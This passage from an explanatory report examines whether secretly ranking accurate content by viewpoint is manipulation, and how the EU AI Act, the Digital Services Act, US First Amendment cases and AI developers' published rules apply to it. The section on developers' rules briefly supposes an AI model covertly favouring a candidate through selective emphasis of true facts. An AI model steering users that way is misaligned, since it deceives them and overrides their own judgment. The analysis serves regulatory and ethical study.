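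The size of a ranking's effect matters more for how much harm it does than for whether it is manipulation. A tiny effect makes a covert ranking less harmful, but no more honest. A covert ranking that shifts a close election does more damage than one that shifts opinions about zoos. An engagement algorithm that made millions of people slightly more hostile as a side effect could do harm without manipulating anyone into a political opinion. Manipulation can also leave its target better off, as the articles about calories did. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, few philosophers, if any, think that manipulation is wrong only when it harms the person manipulated. A more common view is that it is wrong unless something defeats or outweighs the objection to it.

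Susser and colleagues argue that the deeper harm is to autonomy, people's capacity to make their own choices for reasons they can endorse. Klenk and Hancock (2019) reply in *Autonomy and online manipulation* that a person can be manipulated and still be fully autonomous, so a loss of autonomy needs separate evidence. The ranking experiments do not provide it, because they show that people clicked, answered or voted differently, which is compatible with either view.

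Sophie Gibert argues that wrongful manipulation is wrong only because it violates some other right. For a search engine, that is most plausibly the user's right to the service the company claims to provide. A financial adviser who secretly recommends funds for the commission wrongs a client even if the funds do well. Similarly, a company that promised relevance and secretly ranked by viewpoint would wrong its users even if nobody changed their mind. Which rankings wrong users in this way depends on what companies have promised about their rankings and what the law requires them to disclose.

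## Laws and company rules on influence by ordering

Suppose that a month before an election, a search company secretly ranks accurate articles favouring one candidate above accurate ones favouring the rival. The European Union's ban on manipulative AI probably doesn't cover this, because the ban requires certain kinds of harm and a changed vote is hard to classify as one. The EU's disclosure and risk rules fit the case better, but enforcement on feeds has so far mainly concerned addiction and mental health. In the United States, the Constitution may protect the company's right to rank articles this way.

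### The EU ban on manipulative AI

Article 5(1)(a) of the EU's AI Act bans certain manipulative systems outright. The first draft covered only subliminal techniques. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*, later amendments added manipulative and deceptive ones and extended the ban to harmful effects that nobody intended. In its guidelines, the European Commission breaks the ban into four conditions, all of which a case must meet:

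1. Someone sells, supplies or uses an AI system.
2. The system uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques.
3. The techniques aim to distort people's behaviour materially, or have that effect. They must appreciably impair people's ability to make an informed decision, so that people decide differently.
4. The distorted behaviour causes significant harm or is reasonably likely to.

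The European Commission's February 2025 guidelines on prohibited AI practices are not binding. The EU's Court of Justice has the final say on interpretation (*Commission publishes the Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence (AI) practices*, 2025).

The search company meets the first condition if it uses machine learning to sort pages by viewpoint. It probably also meets the second. The Commission's examples of subliminal techniques include "misdirection", in which a system draws attention to some content so that people don't notice other content. A slanted ranking does something close to this, but most of the other examples are images or sounds that people cannot consciously perceive, whereas anyone can scroll down to the rival's articles.

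"Purposefully manipulative" is a better description. The Commission applies it to techniques that aim to influence people in ways that undermine their free choice, typically by exploiting cognitive biases. Position bias is an obvious candidate. The company need not intend any harm. The ban can also cover influence that people notice but cannot resist, so on this point the law is closer to Klenk's account of manipulation than to the view that manipulation must be hidden. The Commission treats recommendations as lawful persuasion if the algorithm is transparent and users have control over it.

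It is less clear that the third condition is met. The company aims to change votes, and the Commission accepts an aim without proof that votes changed. It also notes, drawing on consumer law, that the way accurate information is presented can mislead people. But the influence must be more than minor, and regulators normally judge it by its likely effect on an average member of the group the system targets.

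The choice of group could therefore decide the case. A biased ranking moved 18.6% of Americans who were choosing between two unfamiliar Australians, but only 3.6% of undecided Indian voters in their own election. The average Indian participant would have voted the same way under any of the rankings. The average-person test is a legal judgment and does not require that any particular percentage of people change their minds, but moving 3.6% of voters is still weak evidence of a substantial impairment.

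The case is most likely to fail on the fourth condition, significant harm. The Commission lists physical, psychological, financial and economic harms. Wider harm to society can add to these, but the effects on individuals must always be "material and significant". Changing someone's vote does not injure them or make them poorer. However, the number of people affected does count, and the Act names democracy among the values it protects, so a regulator could argue that swinging an election is significant harm. Denemark (2025), in *Regulating the Unseen*, calls significant harm an ambiguous notion in the related context of disinformation. But the Commission says regulators should read the bans narrowly because they carry the Act's highest fines, up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover.

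The same ranking method could be illegal when used on another subject. If a company listed accurate reports of a treatment's rare side effects above accurate reports of its benefits, some patients might refuse a treatment they needed and suffer physical harm. The ban therefore depends more on the stakes of the decision than on how dishonest the ranking is. EU consumer law does not require significant harm, but it protects people's decisions as consumers, so it is poorly suited to votes.

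Enforcement of the AI Act has barely begun. Amendments from July 2026 gave the EU's AI Office sole supervision of AI systems built into very large platforms and search engines, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), so the office would handle this case. Denmark's regulator has finished its first inspections for banned practices, including in the telemarketing industry, according to Digitaliseringsstyrelsen's *Første tilsyn med forbudt AI-praksis er afsluttet* (2026). The enforcement test described in Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) concerns incidents at AI companies. There appears to be no decision yet on whether a ranking can break Article 5(1)(a).

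### The Digital Services Act

Several articles of the EU's Digital Services Act (DSA), which directly regulates online platforms and search engines, apply to ranking. Article 27 requires platforms to state the main parameters of their recommender systems in their terms and conditions, including the most significant criteria and why they matter. A platform that listed relevance, popularity and date but secretly sorted by viewpoint would break this rule even if the ranking did not change anyone's opinion.

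Article 27 has two gaps. It applies to online platforms, which the DSA treats separately from search engines, so it covers a video site more clearly than the search company. A separate 2019 EU regulation required search engines to describe their main ranking parameters. The word "main" could also let companies evade the rule. A company could rank by relevance, use viewpoint only to break ties, and argue that a tie-breaker is not a main parameter, even though it would decide the whole order of ten equally relevant articles.

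Articles 34 and 35 of the Digital Services Act require very large platforms and search engines, those with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, to assess the risks their systems create, including risks to elections and civic discourse, and to take reasonable steps to reduce them. They don't require harm to any individual, so they suit the election case better than the AI Act does. But the company writes the first assessment, and a company that hides its ranking from users is unlikely to describe it there. The Commission can, however, order a company to explain the design, logic and testing of its algorithms.

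Article 38 requires these large services to offer at least one version of each recommender system that does not use profiling, meaning the automated use of personal data to assess or predict someone's interests or behaviour. This does little against the covert ranking, because putting the same candidate first for everybody requires no personal data. A user who switched off profiling could still get that order.

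Article 25 may apply to ranking. It forbids platforms to design or organise their interfaces in a way that deceives or manipulates users, and it has no threshold of significant harm. eucrim's *Overview of the Latest Developments Under the Digital Services Act* reports that the Commission relied on it in December 2025, when it fined X €120 million in the first decision of its kind under the DSA. The Article 25 part of the case concerned X's blue checkmark, which anyone could buy but users could take as proof that X had verified the account holder's identity. A high rank that users take as a sign of relevance could mislead them in a similar way. This argument is untested and, like Article 27, would be easier to use against a platform than against a search engine.

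### Enforcement on feeds up to late 2026

The Commission is paying more attention to recommender systems, but mainly as a cause of compulsive use. In February 2026 it preliminarily found that TikTok had failed to assess and reduce the risks of its addictive design, including autoplay and a highly personalised feed. TikTok called this an "entirely meritless depiction", according to Loyens & Loeff's *The Commission takes the lead*. In July the Commission made a similar finding about Instagram and Facebook. MediaPost's *EU Commission* (2026) says that finding also covered their personalised recommendation algorithms.

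The finding closest to ranking came in November 2026, in the European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok’s ‘For You’ feed in breach*. It concerns "rabbit holes", in which the feed recommends more and more videos on a subject once someone shows interest in it. *Can the EU Make TikTok Take Responsibility for Its Rabbit Holes?* (Isola, 2026) explains that the Commission was concerned about sequences of videos on sadness, isolation or body image. TikTok disputes the finding and could be fined up to 6% of its worldwide turnover, according to Bot Mutiny's *TikTok For You Feed Breaches DSA, EU Finds* (2026).

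This preliminary finding matters for political ranking because the Commission objected to repeated exposure, without claiming that each video was illegal or false. If the finding is upheld, a platform could break Articles 34 and 35 through the sequence of lawful items it recommends. A similar case about politics would be harder to make. Here the Commission can point to research on mental health and to vulnerable teenagers, but the evidence on how feeds affect political attitudes is mixed, and people disagree about which political changes are harmful.

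The Commission has also opened cases that touch on elections, including a December 2024 investigation into whether TikTok had done enough about outsiders exploiting its recommender system around Romania's presidential election. That case concerns outsiders manipulating a platform's ranking, whereas the search company manipulates its own. Vergnolle (2026) argues in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act* that if regulators cannot enforce the DSA effectively when a chatbot produces sexual images of children, they are unlikely to do better with more contested kinds of harm.

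### Curation as protected speech in the United States

American law starts from a platform's freedom to choose how it arranges posts. *Moody v. NetChoice, LLC* (2024) concerned Texas and Florida laws that restricted how large platforms moderate and arrange posts. The U.S. Supreme Court majority treated compiling and curating other people's speech as expressive activity that the First Amendment protects, and held that a state may not interfere with private speech to promote "its own vision of ideological balance". The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2024) notes that this protection includes decisions to promote or demote posts.

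In a passage that JD Supra quotes, the Court left open whether the protection extends to algorithms that "respond solely to how users act online". The digital rights group EFF says the Court analysed only Facebook's News Feed and YouTube's homepage. In a separate opinion, which The Volokh Conspiracy reprints in part, Justice Samuel Alito asked whether decisions by AI algorithms are as expressive as human ones when even the algorithms' makers cannot fully explain them.

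By this reasoning, a search company that deliberately ranks results to favour a candidate has a strong claim to protection, because it is expressing a view much as a newspaper does through its editorial choices. The company has a weaker claim if its algorithm promotes whatever people click on, because that ranking expresses nothing in particular. The deliberately biased ranking, which most accounts of manipulation condemn, may therefore be harder for an American government to regulate.

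Secrecy may weaken the company's legal position. The First Amendment gives little protection to businesses that lie to customers about their services, so a company that promised results based only on relevance but ranked them on other grounds could face a deception claim. The privacy group EPIC reads *Moody* narrowly, arguing that governments may not regulate curation to create political balance but may regulate it for other valid reasons. A general duty to disclose ranking criteria would be more open to legal challenge. In 2024 a federal appeals court blocked parts of a California law that required platforms to report how they defined and handled categories such as hate speech.

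Later cases have depended on what an algorithm does, and courts and litigants have described TikTok's in opposite ways. Illinois, which is suing TikTok, argues that the recommender system is not expressive because it only maximises engagement. The JOLT Digest, from a Harvard law journal, agrees and supports state trial courts that have taken this approach. But in *Anderson v. TikTok* (2024), a case about videos of a dangerous "blackout challenge", a federal appeals court found that the algorithm was "not based solely on a user's online inputs", as the Federalist Society reports. The court treated the recommendations as TikTok's own speech, which removed the protection of Section 230, the federal law that generally shields platforms from liability for users' posts.

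AEI, a think tank, warns that some judges now see *Moody* as a way to end Section 230's protection for personalised algorithms. This would change little for the covert ranking, because Section 230 matters when someone has a legal claim for an injury, and a voter who read accurate articles in a slanted order probably has none.

State laws on ranking mostly protect children. California and New York restrict feeds that use minors' personal data unless a parent consents, and in 2025 a federal appeals court let most of California's law stand. In a related case, EPIC (2026) argued that feeds built on behavioural profiling are not expressive, since they select posts by users' behaviour regardless of the message. Like Article 38, these laws don't cover a slanted order that is the same for everyone, because it uses no personal data.

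### AI developers' own rules

The published rules of two AI developers address selective emphasis more directly than the laws do. OpenAI's Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave, forbids the assistant from steering users in pursuit of its own agenda. The February 2025 version lists "selective emphasis or omission of certain viewpoints" among its examples of steering. Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, rules out creating false impressions through "technically true statements or selective framings". It also suggests testing for manipulation by asking whether Claude would be comfortable disclosing how it is influencing someone.

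An assistant that covertly favoured one candidate in its choice of true facts would break both sets of rules, whatever effect it had. But the rules mainly govern what the model does on its own initiative. A slant can also come from whoever instructs it, as when Xu and colleagues asked GPT-4o for one-sided summaries, or from a search engine that supplies its sources and ranks them by viewpoint.

OpenAI and Anthropic both test their models for political bias. In October 2025, OpenAI reported an evaluation with about 500 prompts and five measures, one of which was whether answers covered the sides unequally. A month later, Anthropic described a test that compares the quality of models' answers to paired requests from opposing political positions, and released it so that others could repeat it. Both tests are useful checks on wording and omission, but neither measured how an assistant orders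 the sources it retrieves. The companies also chose the prompts and the standard for passing.

### What regulators would have to detect

Governments could ban a harmful effect, require disclosure, give users a choice of ranking or require balance. Each would need different evidence.

| Approach | Example | What a regulator has to detect | Main problem with a covert viewpoint ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
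| Ban an effect | AI Act, Article 5(1)(a) | A material change in decisions, and significant harm | Effects on informed voters are small, and a changed vote may not count as harm |
| Require disclosure | DSA, Article 27 | A difference between the stated and the actual criteria | Proof usually requires internal records |
| Offer a choice | DSA, Article 38 | Whether a real alternative exists and people can find it | The alternative may have the same slant |
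| Require balance | The aim of the Texas law in *Moody* | The viewpoint of every item, and which sides deserve space | Regulators have to judge political content |

Proving that a ranking shifted opinion takes a large experiment. Suppose a third of undecided voters support a candidate and a regulator wants a four-in-five chance of detecting a shift. The experiment would need about 2,800 people in each of two groups to detect the shift of 3.6 percentage points found in India, and about 35,000 in each to detect a shift of one point. It would also have to run on the company's real system, probably before the election was over. A ban based on a ranking's effects is more practical for medical or financial decisions, where harm to individuals is easier to show.

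Disclosure suits the covert ranking best because the wrong lies in the difference between how a company ranks and what it tells people. Auditors can look for that difference from outside by checking whether viewpoint predicts rank after they allow for the published criteria. If ten articles are equally good and five favour one side, a random order would put those five on top once in 252 times. The same side's articles would come out on top for three unrelated questions only about once in 16 million times. But it is difficult to judge whether articles are equally good, and a skew alone does not show intent. To show intent, investigators would need the ranking code, the company's records of its own tests, or staff messages.

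Disclosure also protects users only if they see it. Few people read terms and conditions, and even the warning banner in Epstein and colleagues' experiment removed less than half of the effect. The main value of disclosure may be legal, because regulators can punish a specific false statement about ranking.

It is easy to check whether a company offers a choice of ranking, but many people keep the default, and a newest-first feed can show them more untrustworthy content, as it did on Facebook. Choice would protect people better if it included rankings made outside the company. Piccardi and colleagues showed that this is technically possible by building a browser extension that reranks feeds on X, although the language model it relied on would also need checking.

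A rule requiring balanced rankings would take the most work to enforce. Someone would have to rate the viewpoint of every page, as Epstein and colleagues paid people to do for 30 pages, and decide when one side's evidence is too weak to deserve equal space. A national rule would also give the government influence over the order in which people see political articles, including articles about the government itself.
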